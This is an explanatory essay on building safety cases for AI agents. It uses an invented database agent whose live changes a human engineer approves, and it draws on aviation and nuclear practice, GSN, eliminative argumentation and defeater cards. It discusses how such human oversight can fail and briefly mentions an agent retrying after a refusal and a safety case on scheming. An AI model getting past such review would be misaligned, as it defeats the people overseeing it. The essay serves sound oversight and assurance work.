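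Generic standards can give the same false reassurance. The FAA's guide to flight testing contained the sentence "It is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action", and then listed ways to relieve heavy control forces. A manufacturer could follow this guidance without showing that a pilot would act immediately in response to the specific fault it was assessing. Other FAA guidance made such assumptions partly conditional on warnings and controls designed to minimise crew errors, but the NTSB found that the FAA had not given manufacturers clear direction on multiple alerts.

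People can also perform better in a test than in ordinary work. Pilots assessing a hazard in a simulator have reason to expect trouble, unlike a crew on a routine departure. The NTSB cites research showing that pilots get few chances to practise for emergencies, and that competing alerts can narrow their attention and delay their response.

Records of normal operation have a different weakness, because an attentive person may be preventing failures that would otherwise appear in them. The Lion Air flight before the first accident landed, so it would count as a success in a record of crashes alone. Similarly, the database company went a year without data loss while an engineer was approving every live change. ONR warns against relying on operating experience alone because people may also under-report failures.

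Finally, the people who assume a human response may never meet the people who have to provide it. Boeing assumed how pilots would respond, the FAA accepted the assumption, and crews at airlines in Indonesia and Ethiopia had to respond that way. Crews may also pass back incomplete information. After the earlier Lion Air flight, the captain told an engineer about two disagreement alerts and a warning light, but the NTSB does not list the repeated nose-down movements among the problems he reported.

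ONR's *Safety cases* (2026) addresses the split between the people who write a safety case and the people who use it. It says that users should help prepare the case, so that it reflects how they work, and that the case should record any assumptions that apply to later stages of the plant's life. With AI agents, the split may be wider because one company develops the model, another deploys it and a third may employ the reviewer.

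### Where the comparison with AI agents is weak

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses methods from established fields, including aerospace and nuclear power, to appraise safety cases for AI alignment. ONR's questions about time, information and training apply to an engineer approving database changes. But safety arguments for AI agents lack some of the facts that make claims about people credible in these industries.

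One difference is the number of decisions. A pilot may go a whole career without a runaway stabiliser, so the main worry is that the emergency will be unfamiliar. The database engineer gives 7,300 approvals a year, so the main worry is that they will stop reading the requests. A reliability figure for one of these tasks is very little evidence of reliability in the other. The pilots also had signs that something was wrong, even if they could not tell what, whereas a request to approve a harmful command may look the same as all the harmless ones before it.

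Airline pilots hold licences and train in emergency procedures. Nuclear sites appoint people they judge to be suitably qualified and experienced. The database company can give the approval job to anyone, so its safety case cannot assume even basic competence. The 737 MAX assumption failed even though the pilots were trained professionals with every reason to prevent a crash, so an untested assumption about an office worker with other duties looks even weaker.

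AI agents are also harder to analyse in advance. Nuclear analysts can work through a list of faults and the tasks that follow from each, but nobody can list every command that a database agent might write. An agent whose command is refused may also try another approach, whereas MCAS could only repeat the same movement. ONR typically expects a full review of a nuclear safety case every ten years, with controls on changes in between. A company may replace its agent's model several times a year, and each new model may make different mistakes.

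In some respects the database company has an easier problem. A database can hold a change until someone approves it, whereas an aircraft must keep flying while its pilots work out what is wrong. The company can also test its premise easily by putting known harmful commands among the engineer's ordinary requests, on a copy of the database, during a normal working day. To avoid repeating Boeing's omission, the company should include in the test the false alarms and interruptions that would accompany a real failure.

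## Stating the premise in Goal Structuring Notation

ONR's Operator Schedule lists the human actions that a safety case relies on. A diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) can also show which claims rely on each action. GSN originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and version 3 of the SCSC standard (2021) defines its rules. The database company could use GSN to include the engineer's approvals in its argument, but its choice of node type would affect what an assessor checked.

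### Nodes, links and scope

GSN has six core types of node:

| Node | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | A reference to background information, or a statement of it |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
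| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for including or wording a goal, or for choosing a strategy |

SCSC defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Context is "a contextual artefact" that defines or limits the scope of a claim. A justification is "a statement of rationale" and does not change what the claim means.

Goal Structuring Notation has two types of link. A SupportedBy link runs from a goal to the goals, strategies or solutions that support it, or from a strategy to the goals beneath it. By drawing these links, the author asserts that the lower nodes are enough to establish the upper one. An InContextOf link connects a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. A solution cannot have an InContextOf link, so an assumption about how the evidence was gathered has to be attached to a goal or strategy higher up. This affects the database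 company, whose missing premise is about the conditions under which it collected a year of evidence.

Context and assumptions apply to the whole argument below the node they are attached to, so the author does not repeat them. Nothing in that argument may contradict the context. A justification applies only to its own node, so an author who needs it elsewhere has to restate or relink it.

The scope rule keeps diagrams short, but someone reading a lower branch may not know about an assumption several pages above. Conflicts can also arise when an author combines arguments that different people wrote. In an example from SCSC, a goal must hold seven days a week, but the supporting argument covers only Monday to Friday. That support is inadequate however good the weekday evidence is. Similarly, if the database engineer worked only on weekdays, the supporting argument would not cover 40 of the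 140 live changes each week (invented figures).

### The database argument, node by node

In GSN, the company's original argument might look like this:

- G1, the top goal: "The agent does not cause unrecoverable loss of customer data."
- C1, context for G1: the configuration record, which lists the agent's model version, tools and permissions.
- C2, context for G1: "A loss is unrecoverable if no backup contains the data."
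- S1, the strategy under G1: "Argument by appeal to testing and a year of live operation."
- J1, a justification for S1: "A year includes every scheduled job, such as the annual archive."
- G2, a goal under S1: "The agent passed the pre-release tests."
- Sn1, the solution for G2: the test report.
- G3, a second goal under S1: "The agent worked on the live database for a year without unrecoverable loss."
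- Sn2, the solution for G3: the incident log.

C1 is especially important for an AI agent. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI system's risks can change with further training, the software around the model or the setting in which it runs. Without C1, a reader could apply old evidence to an agent that has since changed.

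The diagram obeys GSN's rules, and both branches end in evidence. But none of the nine nodes mentions the engineer.

### Four ways to include the premise

SCSC wants one claim per node, so the company should split the human-review premise into two claims: an engineer reviews each live change before it takes effect, and the engineer stops the harmful ones. It can include each claim as context, an assumption, a supported goal or an undeveloped goal.

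Suppose the company attaches "An engineer reviews each live change before it takes effect" to S1 as context. This limits the argument to settings where the review happens, but it presents the review as background, so an assessor may check only that the sentence is clear.

If the company makes the same sentence an assumption, it admits that the argument depends on the review and that the case contains no evidence for it. The assessor then has to decide whether to accept the assumption anyway. An assumption attached to S1 applies to the step from the year's record to the top goal. Attaching it to G1 makes the top claim conditional, so that the agent does not cause unrecoverable loss provided that an engineer reviews its changes. Anyone who relies on the top claim needs to know about that condition. A plan to let the agent apply its own changes would visibly contradict a node in the diagram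 in either case.

If the company states the premise as a supported goal, it must produce evidence, which the assessor can audit. For example, the company could compare the database's log with the approval requests to show that changes reach the engineer. It might find that it cannot support the second claim, that the engineer stops the harmful changes. In the earlier invented example, the engineer stopped only about 60% of them. SCSC advises looking for more evidence and, if there is none, weakening the claim to fit the existing evidence, then revisiting every claim above it. "The engineer stops about 60% of harmful changes" would not support G1 as worded, so the company would have to weaken G1 or add another safeguard, such as backups that the agent cannot delete.

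An undeveloped goal has a small hollow diamond underneath, showing that the author has deliberately left its argument undeveloped. The company would claim that the review happens but acknowledge that the support is missing. An assessor should ask who will provide that support, by when, and whether the agent should work on live data in the meantime. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) calls claims that don't yet have evidence "aspirational". It warns that they can become self-fulfilling prophecies unless somebody examines them critically and looks for evidence against them.

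The choice also affects what software can find. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a standard that helps different tools exchange assurance cases. In the mapping in SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM*, an ordinary goal becomes a claim labelled "asserted", an undeveloped goal "needsSupport" and an assumption "assumed". A justification becomes "axiomatic", a label for claims that the author treats as true without argument, and so does a statement used as context. If the company's tool searched the converted case for assumed claims, it would find the engineer's review if the company had made it an assumption, but not if it had made it context. (The conversion code published with the mapping does not actually set the label for context, but the search would miss the claim either way.)

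### When an assumption should become a goal

SCSC says that if a claim has no supporting evidence, its truth should be self-evident to practitioners in the field. This suggests a rule: **an assumption should become a goal if the argument would fail without it and a competent practitioner could reasonably doubt it.**

For example, the company's argument would fail if the database did not execute commands as written, but few database engineers would doubt that it does, so this can remain an assumption. Somebody might well doubt that the engineer answers every request within an hour, but the argument doesn't need that claim if the agent waits for an answer, because a late one does no harm. The argument would fail if the human-review premise were false, and somebody might well doubt that premise, so it should be a goal.

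If the company has no evidence for such a goal, it should leave the goal undeveloped or weaken the top claim. Relabelling the goal as an assumption would make the diagram look finished without making the agent safer.

Choosing between an assumption and a goal is harder when the author of the safety case does not control whether the statement is true. A company that sells a database agent cannot show that each customer will employ a competent engineer to review the agent's changes, so it can honestly state this dependence as an assumption. The customer can obtain the evidence, so its own safety case should make the same statement a goal. Otherwise, each company could rely on the other to provide the evidence.

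### Warnings that help to find hidden premises

SCSC describes several common mistakes that can hide a premise, such as using context where an assumption belongs. In its example, the goal is that a system fails less than once in a million years, and the context node contains the statement "System has no common mode failures", meaning that no single cause can disable several parts at once. If this is false, the failure rate could be much higher. SCSC says the statement would be more appropriate as an assumption. An assessor can find this mistake by checking, for each context node, whether the goal could become false if the node's statement were false.

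Strategies can hide premises too. A strategy should only describe how the argument works, so SCSC would reword "Interlocks used" as "Argument by appeal to the use of interlocks". Deleting every strategy should not affect the logic. Suppose S1 in the database argument read "Argument by appeal to a year of supervised operation". The word "supervised" would then express the human-review premise, and no goal beneath S1 would support it. Deleting S1 would remove the only reference to supervision, which shows that a claim is missing.

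The leap of faith in the industrial press example was between two goals, but one can also occur between a goal and its evidence. In another of SCSC's examples, the goal is that a plant meets a requirement for "defence in depth" (several layers of protection), and the only support is a solution labelled "Plant design". A reader cannot tell which features of the design are relevant. In the database argument, the leap is from G3, a year without loss, to G1, a general claim about the agent. An intermediate goal such as "Conditions that affected last year's result will continue" would prompt the company to list those conditions, which should include the engineer's approvals.

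SCSC also warns authors about vague words, including "effective", "timely" and "appropriate". "The company ensures timely and effective review of appropriate changes" contains all three and does not mention a person. "An engineer approves or rejects each live change before the database runs it" is much easier to check. It may also be harder to support, because SCSC tells authors to make sure they can justify words like "each" and "all".

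The database company probably started with its test report and incident log, then looked for a claim they could support. For authors who build an argument upwards from evidence, SCSC recommends checking back down after adding each higher goal and asking whether the step relied on any assumptions. In SCSC's example, the author might find that an analysis is useful only if competent people did it. The equivalent question for the company is who else helped prevent data loss that year.

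### Assessing an argument in stages

SCSC sets out four steps for assessing an argument, followed by an audit of the evidence. The steps become more difficult as they go on, and an assessor may stop if a problem at one step would undermine the next. Applied to the database company's original argument, they would go roughly as follows:

1. **Comprehension.** The assessor identifies the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. In a prose safety case this can take what SCSC calls "industrial archaeology", but the GSN diagram makes it easy.
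2. **Well-formedness.** The assessor looks for circular reasoning, claims without support and evidence with no clear role. Software can do some of this. The company's argument passes.
3. **Expressive sufficiency.** The assessor asks whether the author has explained enough for a reader to understand the argument fully. A request for more context about the year of live operation could bring the engineer to light.
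4. **Criticism and defeat.** The assessor judges whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion. The year's record concerns an agent and an engineer working together, so it is less relevant to a claim about the agent alone. If the engineer also approved changes during the tests, the two branches of the argument are not independent.
5. **Evidence audit.** The assessor checks that the test report and incident log exist, are trustworthy and support the claims that cite them. The log is accurate, so G3 passes.

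During the audit, SCSC also expects assessors to consider facts that the author left out and to ask whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. That could happen here if the engineer stopped reviewing changes. These steps give an assessor several opportunities to ask about the engineer, but SCSC acknowledges that spotting an omission takes extensive knowledge of the field. An assessor who knows little about how companies approve database changes may miss every opportunity.

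### What a context node asserts

Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument Confidence*, examined version 1 of the standard and found that readers could interpret the same context node in different ways. In one of the standard's examples, the goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate, and a context node cites the "Control System Definition". This could mean that:

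- the system in operation matches the definition;
- the argument is about the system that the document defines; or
- the reader can look in the document for details.

The first is a claim that may be false, and the conclusion may depend on it. The second only clarifies which system the goal refers to. The third has an uncertain effect, because a reader might rely on anything in the document.

Graydon ruled out the first reading because the standard said that context must not support the truth of a claim. But a method he had helped develop used context in that way. In its insulin pump example, the argument covered each hazard on a list, and the list appeared as context. The conclusion depended on the list being complete, but no goal stated that it was, so that claim had to come from the context node.

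If two assessors divide a large argument between them, this ambiguity could leave a claim unchecked. In Graydon's scenario, the first assessor thinks that a context node citing a hazard list merely explains a term, so he or she doesn't check the list. The second assesses a lower part of the argument and assumes that someone has already confirmed that the list is suitable. A serious hazard could then go unnoticed. Graydon does not report a real case, but the mistake requires only that each assessor interpret the node reasonably.

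The database company could cause the same confusion with a context node that reads "Change procedure: peer review required". One assessor takes this to identify the company's procedure and sees nothing to verify. The other, who is assessing the year of live operation, takes it to mean that a colleague reviewed every change. Neither asks to see the approval records. Even the procedure document would show only that the company requires peer review, not that the review takes place or that the rule covers changes made by an agent.

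Graydon proposed that context nodes should only explain terms. Each would have the form "X : Y", where Y is the meaning of X, and an assessor would judge the argument as if Y replaced X wherever it appeared. "Change procedure: peer review required" fails this test because "peer review required" is not what "change procedure" means. The company could instead write "Change procedure: document CP-4, version 2" (an invented reference) and put the claim that an engineer reviews each change in a goal. Graydon revised the insulin pump argument in the same way, adding a goal that the hazard log contains all credible hazards.

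He accepts that his rule makes arguments wordier, and he had few published examples to test it on. But the rule suits the human-review premise because it stops an author from presenting a claim about people's behaviour as a definition.

Version 3 does not adopt this rule. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a set of slides comparing versions 2 and 3, lists no new definition of context among the changes. Version 3 still bans context that supports the truth of a claim, yet it says that a contextual statement "makes an assertion". SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), written for version 2, classifies a context node by its content. A sentence naming a project's contractors is a claim, while "System design description (Ref Y)" is a reference to a document. "Change procedure: peer review required" seems to be both. Splitting it into two nodes would satisfy SCSC's rule that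 a node should contain only one claim or reference, but an assessor still could not tell from the nodes who has to check the claim.

Some recent AI safety cases avoid the problem because they use a different notation. Lee and colleagues base their template on Claims–Arguments–Evidence, which had no context node when Graydon compared it with Goal Structuring Notation. Without that node, an author would have to state the engineer's review as a claim or leave it in the surrounding text.

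### Assurance claim points

Version 3 adds a way to show that a context node needs checking, called an assurance claim point. This is a small solid square that marks part of a diagram and refers the reader to a separate argument for having confidence in that part. Not every part of a diagram needs one, but SCSC recommends them for assertions that are critical or unusual, or where confidence is hard to demonstrate.

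A square on the link to a context node concerns whether the cited material is appropriate for the claim, while a square on the node itself concerns whether the material is trustworthy. SCSC illustrates both with the insulin pump, whose design document appears as context. The document might be untrustworthy because it is the wrong version or the word processor corrupted it. Even a document without errors might be inappropriate, because a patient has altered the pump and the document no longer describes it.

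A square on the node for the database company's change procedure would mark a need for evidence that the document is accurate and current. A square on the link would concern whether the procedure applies to an agent's changes and whether engineers still follow it. An engineer who has stopped following the procedure is like a patient who has altered the pump, because in both cases the document is accurate but practice has changed.

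SCSC's example answers the concern about altered pumps with two arguments. The first is that people generally consider the patients responsible and nobody has reported tampering. The second is that the pump's automatic checks would probably detect tampering and raise an alarm. The first argument is weak support for a premise about human behaviour, so the database company should not rely on the equivalent claim that its engineers are conscientious and nobody has reported a skipped review. Automatic checks are stronger support. If the database rejects any change without an approval record, the company has good evidence that someone approves each change, though not that they read it first.

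A claim point can also make an assumption unnecessary. In another of SCSC's examples, an argument includes the assumption that its list of hazards is complete and correct. The author can remove this assumption after adding a claim point with an argument that supports it. The company could likewise replace an assumption about its change procedure with an argument that engineers follow the procedure.

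### What GSN cannot establish

SCSC states that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. An assumption node that reads "An engineer reviews each live change before it takes effect" follows the rules of the notation whether or not the company employs an engineer. If the engineer changes jobs, the diagram stays the same until somebody updates it.

GSN also cannot supply a premise that nobody has thought of. The company's original nine nodes would have satisfied its rules, so an assessor would have had to notice that the engineer was missing. Version 3 lets authors add objections to a diagram, but someone has to think of them first.

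## Eliminative argumentation and the reasons the premise may be false

In eliminative argumentation, people writing an argument routinely list and remove its defeaters, which are the specific reasons to doubt it. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) bases the approach on Francis Bacon's idea that confidence in a hypothesis grows as people rule out reasons for doubting it. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes confidence as "absence of doubt".

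In eliminative argumentation, a good result supports a safety claim only once somebody can say which doubt it removes. The database company's year without data loss does not rule out the possibility that an engineer was catching the agent's mistakes.

### Three types of defeater

Goodenough and colleagues write an everyday argument in the form "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …". E is the evidence, C is the claim, and the rest are exceptions. The list ends in dots because nobody can ever be sure of having found every exception. Toulmin's argument that Harry is British because he was born in Bermuda has exceptions of three types:

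- **A rebutting defeater attacks the claim.** If Harry has renounced his citizenship, he is not British, wherever he was born.
- **An undermining defeater attacks the evidence.** If Harry was in fact born in London, the evidence is wrong, although he may still be British.
- **An undercutting defeater attacks the inference.** If neither of Harry's parents was British or settled in Bermuda, being born there did not make him British. He might have become British later, but his birthplace is no longer a reason to think so.

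The database company originally argued that the agent does not cause unrecoverable loss, using the incident log as part of its evidence. A rebutting defeater might be that the agent can delete backups, and an undermining defeater might be that the log omits some losses. Neither concerns the engineer. The undercutting defeater "Unless somebody was stopping the agent's mistakes" leads directly to the human-review premise.

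### Counting the doubts

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply the method to the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. They begin doubts about claims and inferences with "unless" and doubts about evidence with "but". One piece of evidence is a set of logs showing no user errors, which prompts four doubts:

- But the logs were inaccurate.
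- Unless there were too few trials to reveal every ambiguity.
- Unless the users were atypical.
- Unless the conditions of use were atypical.

The other evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities. It raises two more doubts: the reviewers may have looked at an old design, and their review process may have been deficient. In the example, four of the six doubts have been dealt with, leaving the two about atypical users and conditions. Goodenough and colleagues write this as 4|6, or "four out of six". They count only the most specific doubts, because these replace the more general ones above them.

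The count is not a probability, so 4|6 cannot be simplified to 2|3, which would wrongly imply that there were only three doubts and that one remained. A count of 0|6 means that nobody has removed any of the six doubts about a claim, not that the claim is false.

Goodenough and colleagues show the difference with a program made of four blocks of code. They consider only errors that would show up every time a block ran, and suppose each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one. A single successful test that runs three of the blocks raises the probability that the program has no such error only from 0.996 to 0.999, but it raises the count from 0|4 to 3|4. The count is more informative about what the test achieved and shows that one block remains untested.

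Counts can also be added across claims. Suppose one supporting claim has *i* of its *m* doubts eliminated, another has *j* of *n*, and the claim they support has *k* of its own *p*. The total is then (*i* + *j* + *k*) out of (*m* + *n* + *p*), as long as no doubt appears twice.

### Doubting the approval log

Suppose the database company adds the claim "An engineer stops harmful live changes" and supports it with last year's approval log. The log contains 7,300 approvals, one for each live change. The unstated rule is that if an engineer approved every change that ran, engineers stop the harmful ones. (The company's findings below are invented.)

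A rebutting defeater is "Unless some harmful commands skip approval". The company compares the approval log with the database's log and finds an approval for every live change. But it had classed 380 of the agent's 400 daily actions as unable to touch live data, and a misclassified command would run without an approval request. The argument therefore has a hidden premise, that the company sorted the actions correctly. The company now runs those 380 actions from a read-only account and makes the database reject any live change without an approval record. It tests this by trying unapproved commands from each of the agent's accounts on a copy of the database, which rejects them all. The company considers this defeater eliminated.

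One undermining defeater is "But a script clicked 'approve'". An engineer who was tired of clicking could have automated the approvals, and the log would look the same. The hidden premise is that each record represents a person's decision. The company looks for approvals given within a second of the request or while the engineer was on holiday, and finds none. A script with random delays could pass that check, so the company starts requiring engineers to touch a physical security key for each approval. This makes future records more trustworthy but cannot verify last year's. The company judges the remaining doubt to be small and accepts it as residual.

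An undercutting defeater is "Unless engineers approve changes they cannot judge". Even if a person gave every approval, that person may not have understood the commands. The hidden premise is that an engineer who approves a change has recognised it as harmless. The company splits this doubt into three: whether the screen shows enough information, whether the engineers have enough skill, and whether they have enough time. It cannot resolve these doubts from the log, so all three remain until it tests the engineers with known harmful commands.

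| Doubt | Type | Hidden premise | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unless the agent can make a live change without approval | Rebutting | The approval step cannot be bypassed | Eliminated |
| Unless the company misclassified some actions | Rebutting | The company sorted the actions correctly | Eliminated |
| But a script clicked "approve" | Undermining | Each record represents a person's decision | Residual |
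| Unless the screen leaves out something important | Undercutting | Engineers see the information that matters | Open |
| Unless the engineers lack the skill | Undercutting | Engineers understand the commands | Open |
| Unless the engineers lack the time | Undercutting | Engineers read each request properly | Open |

If the test showed that engineers recognise only 70% of harmful commands, as in the earlier invented example, it would confirm that engineers approve some changes they cannot judge. According to Goodenough and colleagues, the only choices then are to fix the system or change the claim. In their example, one might still claim that a system that fails in the cold works reliably above freezing. The database company could improve the review, or it could claim only that an engineer approves each live change. The weaker claim is true, but it would do much less to show that customer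 data is safe.

### Does the count mean anything?

The table gives a count of 2|6. If the company had not divided the undercutting doubt, the count would have been 2|4 with the same evidence and engineers. Goodenough and colleagues found the same effect in their program example, where the same test scored 3|4 when they counted blocks and 1|2 when they counted paths through the program. They therefore warn against comparing the counts of different arguments.

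A more serious objection is that the count gives trivial and important doubts the same weight. The company could add ten easy doubts about the log's file format, eliminate them all and report 12|16, and still not know whether its engineers understood what they approved.

Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that some defeaters are more likely or more important than others, and said they were studying how to account for this. In their later paper, they wrote that the total is "not so interesting" and that the remaining doubts matter most, because people can decide whether each one deserves more work. This is a good reply, but it means that the method is useful mainly for its list of doubts rather than for the ratio.

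Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, replace the count with explicit judgements. They also speak of "resolving" doubts, because it is often impossible to eliminate one completely. In their example, the doubt is that a sorting routine contains a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that it does not, and adding a formal proof gives high confidence. They write these rules into the argument, so an assessor can dispute them. The database company might similarly decide that its approval log alone gives low confidence, and that the log combined with a good result from a realistic test of the engineers gives moderate confidence.

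Another reply is to grade doubts by risk, meaning the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) uses three grades. A significant doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern, so the developers must eliminate or mitigate it. A minor doubt falls below the threshold, but many minor doubts together might exceed it. Negligible doubts stay below it even in combination.

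Their example of minor doubts adding up is human review of the many warnings that software can produce when it analyses code for errors. Each mistaken check might leave behind a bug that rarely causes trouble, but together the missed bugs could cause trouble unacceptably often. The same could happen with the database engineer. If each approval had a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of letting through a destructive change, a single approval would seem safe enough, but over 7,300 independent approvals the chance of at least one such change would be about 52%.

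Bloomfield and Rushby also derive a limit on how much the residual doubts can matter. For a logically valid argument whose residual doubts have all been identified:

**P(claim is false) ≤ P(gaps in the reasoning) + P(faults in the evidence) + P(unsound reasoning steps)**

Suppose the database company puts these at 0.30, 0.01 and 0.01, where 0.30 is the chance that its engineers cannot judge the changes. The chance that the claim is false is then at most 0.32. Removing every doubt about the evidence would lower this limit only to 0.31, though it might improve the count considerably. A doubt as large as 0.30 would almost certainly be significant, so the company could not simply accept it as residual.

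### Assurance 2.0

An author can also write a positive argument and use defeaters to challenge it, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0. Its goal is indefeasible confidence, which is confidence that no credible new information would change the decision the argument supports. Bloomfield and Rushby allow some doubts to remain, as long as people have examined and consciously accepted them. Confidence is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody has noticed, or known doubts that nobody has dealt with.

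Bloomfield and Rushby discuss missing assumptions as a special case, using the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's phrase "unknown knowns" for things people presuppose without realizing it. The engineer's review was probably an unknown known for the database company, since everyone there knew about it and nobody thought to write it down. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding the missing assumption and, where necessary, evidence for it.

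Assurance 2.0 also strongly favours deductive steps, in which the supporting claims, if true, guarantee the claim above. "An engineer approved every live change" does not guarantee "An engineer stops harmful live changes". To make this step deductive, the author would have to add the premise that engineers recognise harmful changes and refuse them. An author who insists on deductive steps could therefore find this premise without listing any defeaters.

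Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out what happens when somebody does raise a defeater. They let people attach one to any part of the argument, even if it is only a vague suspicion that something is wrong. The claim it affects immediately becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top. Somebody then has to investigate:

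- If the defeater is false, it is "refuted", and the original argument stands.
- If the defeater is true, it is "sustained". The developers must change the argument, and perhaps the system, unless the flaw is small enough to accept as a residual risk.

A sustained defeater usually leaves a claim unsupported rather than false, because it may show only that the reasons for the claim are inadequate. The exception is an "exact" defeater, which directly negates the claim, so the claim is false if the defeater is true.

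Defeaters can have defeaters of their own. Suppose an assessor argues that the engineers cannot judge the changes, either because the screen does not show how many rows a command affects or because they have too little time. The company replies with a second defeater, that the screen has shown the number of rows since March. This rebuts the first reason but not the second, so the assessor's defeater is unresolved and the company's claim is still unsupported. Replying that the engineers *can* judge the changes would not help, because it only repeats the original claim. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend aiming a reply at the reasons behind a defeater, as the company did with the number of rows.

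### The case for each approach

The best argument for eliminative argumentation is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Diemert and colleagues give the example of the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The investigation found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. The safety case became largely a paperwork exercise. The database company could easily treat its year without data loss the same way. Having to list the reasons that record might be misleading would make this harder. BlackBerry QNX used the method when certifying its operating system in 2018 and reports that it allowed people to doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence.

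The best argument for Assurance 2.0 is that it gives an assessor a direct explanation of why the system is safe. A list of failed objections is less helpful if the reader cannot see what makes the system work. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague's remark that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". They still keep the refuted defeaters as commentary, which their software can show or hide, so that a later assessor with the same doubt can find the answer.

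The two approaches overlap, since Assurance 2.0 can accommodate a fully eliminative argument, in which the author attaches the exact defeater "the system is unsafe" to the top claim and tries to refute every reason for believing it. Neither approach guarantees that the list of reasons is complete. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that listing doubts replaces the question of whether the supporting claims are sufficient with whether anyone has missed a doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly concede that positive arguments that deal with hazards one by one show only that nobody knows of a circumstance in which the system is unsafe.

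Who looks for defeaters of the human-review premise probably matters more than which approach they use, because spotting an omission takes knowledge of the field. Outsiders can also help, as when the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case on scheming developed a counter-case. Researchers have also experimented with language models that suggest defeaters.

### Drawing challenges in Goal Structuring Notation

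Version 3 of the GSN standard includes a "dialectic extension" for adding challenges to a diagram. Each challenge is a goal or solution, and a dashed line with an open arrowhead connects it to its target. The target can be any node or link, including another challenge. A cross over a node or link shows that a challenge has defeated it.

SCSC warns that it is easy to challenge a piece of evidence by mistake when the problem is the inference drawn from it. The database company's approval log may be accurate, so "Engineers approve changes they cannot judge" should point to the link between the log and the claim. When several goals support another goal, the author cannot challenge the individual links and has to challenge a strategy node between them. In the company's original diagram, "An engineer prevented the losses" would therefore point to S1, the strategy of appealing to testing and a year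 of live operation.

The word "undercut" can cause confusion because sources define it differently. For Goodenough and colleagues, an undercutting defeater attacks an inference. SCSC's guidance on the dialectic extension uses "undercut" for a challenge that consists of evidence, whatever its target, and "rebut" for a challenge that consists of a claim with its own supporting argument. Suppose the company tests its engineers and they approve several harmful commands. The results directly contradict the claim that engineers stop harmful changes, so Goodenough and colleagues would call them a rebutting defeater, while in SCSC's terms they undercut the claim. SCSC acknowledges that another part of its standard uses these terms differently and says it will resolve this in the next version. Until then, authors should state what each challenge attacks.

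SCSC also leaves more to judgement than Assurance 2.0 does. If a challenge defeats S1, experts decide whether the top goal is defeated too, only weakened, or still valid, and SCSC recommends recording their reasons. In Assurance 2.0, the top claim would automatically become unsupported. A finished GSN diagram may still contain defeaters, which can represent residual doubts that people have accepted. An assessor should check that someone did accept them, because an undecided challenge could look much the same.

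### Recording a defeater for later

A defeater recorded as a short sentence in a diagram may not mean much to someone who reads it two years later. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting defeaters. They found several published defeaters so vague that they amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". Their template, the Defeater Card, has sections for what the defeater is, why it matters, who identified it, when and where it applies, and how people are dealing with it.

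The "why" section includes the underlying assumptions. Gohar and colleagues define these as the premises that people use to interpret the evidence and judge whether the defeater is plausible. But their sample card for a drone lists the assumption that sensor noise is the same in every environment, which seems to belong to the safety argument that the defeater challenges. The database company could avoid this ambiguity by recording both types of assumption. A shortened card for its undercutting defeater might look like this, with all details invented:

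| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Open, version 1 |
| Affected part | The inference from the approval log to "An engineer stops harmful live changes" |
| Defeater | Unless engineers approve changes they cannot judge |
| Source | An engineer admitted to approving a command without understanding it |
| Rationale | The log shows that engineers approved the changes, not that they understood them |
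| Assumption in the safety argument | An engineer who approves a change has recognised it as harmless |
| Assumption behind the defeater | Some harmful commands look harmless on the approval screen |
| Severity | High, because a deletion could be permanent |
| Reviewers | A database engineer and a specialist in human factors |
| Trigger | The agent proposes a command that affects several tables, about three times a day |
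| Scope | The approval screen, for live changes only |
| Mitigation | Show the number of affected rows, and test engineers every three months with known harmful commands on a copy of the database |
| Limitations | The tests cover only the kinds of harm that the company has thought of |
| Residual risk | Engineers may still miss unusual commands |
| Re-evaluate when | The agent's model or the approval screen changes, a new engineer takes over, or live changes exceed 30 a day |

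The trigger is what causes the problem, while the last row lists events that should make the company reconsider its conclusions. Gohar and colleagues' criteria call for re-evaluation triggers, but their template has no separate line for them. The database company needs such a line and should name someone to watch for these events.

Evidence that the cards help is still limited. Gohar and colleagues describe two case studies, one on drones and one on circuits made of DNA, and have published 12 more cards covering seven systems, but they have not yet done a user study. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which people leave out or misclassify defeaters to make a safety case look stronger. For example, the database company could write thorough cards about its log files but none about whether its engineers understand the commands.

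## The reviewer as a controller in System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Eliminative argumentation relies on somebody thinking of each doubt. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a step-by-step way to look for what people have missed. Analysts list the people, organisations and software that control a system, then work out how each could control it badly. They examine the engineer who approves the agent's changes in the same way as they examine the agent.

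### Accidents as failures of control

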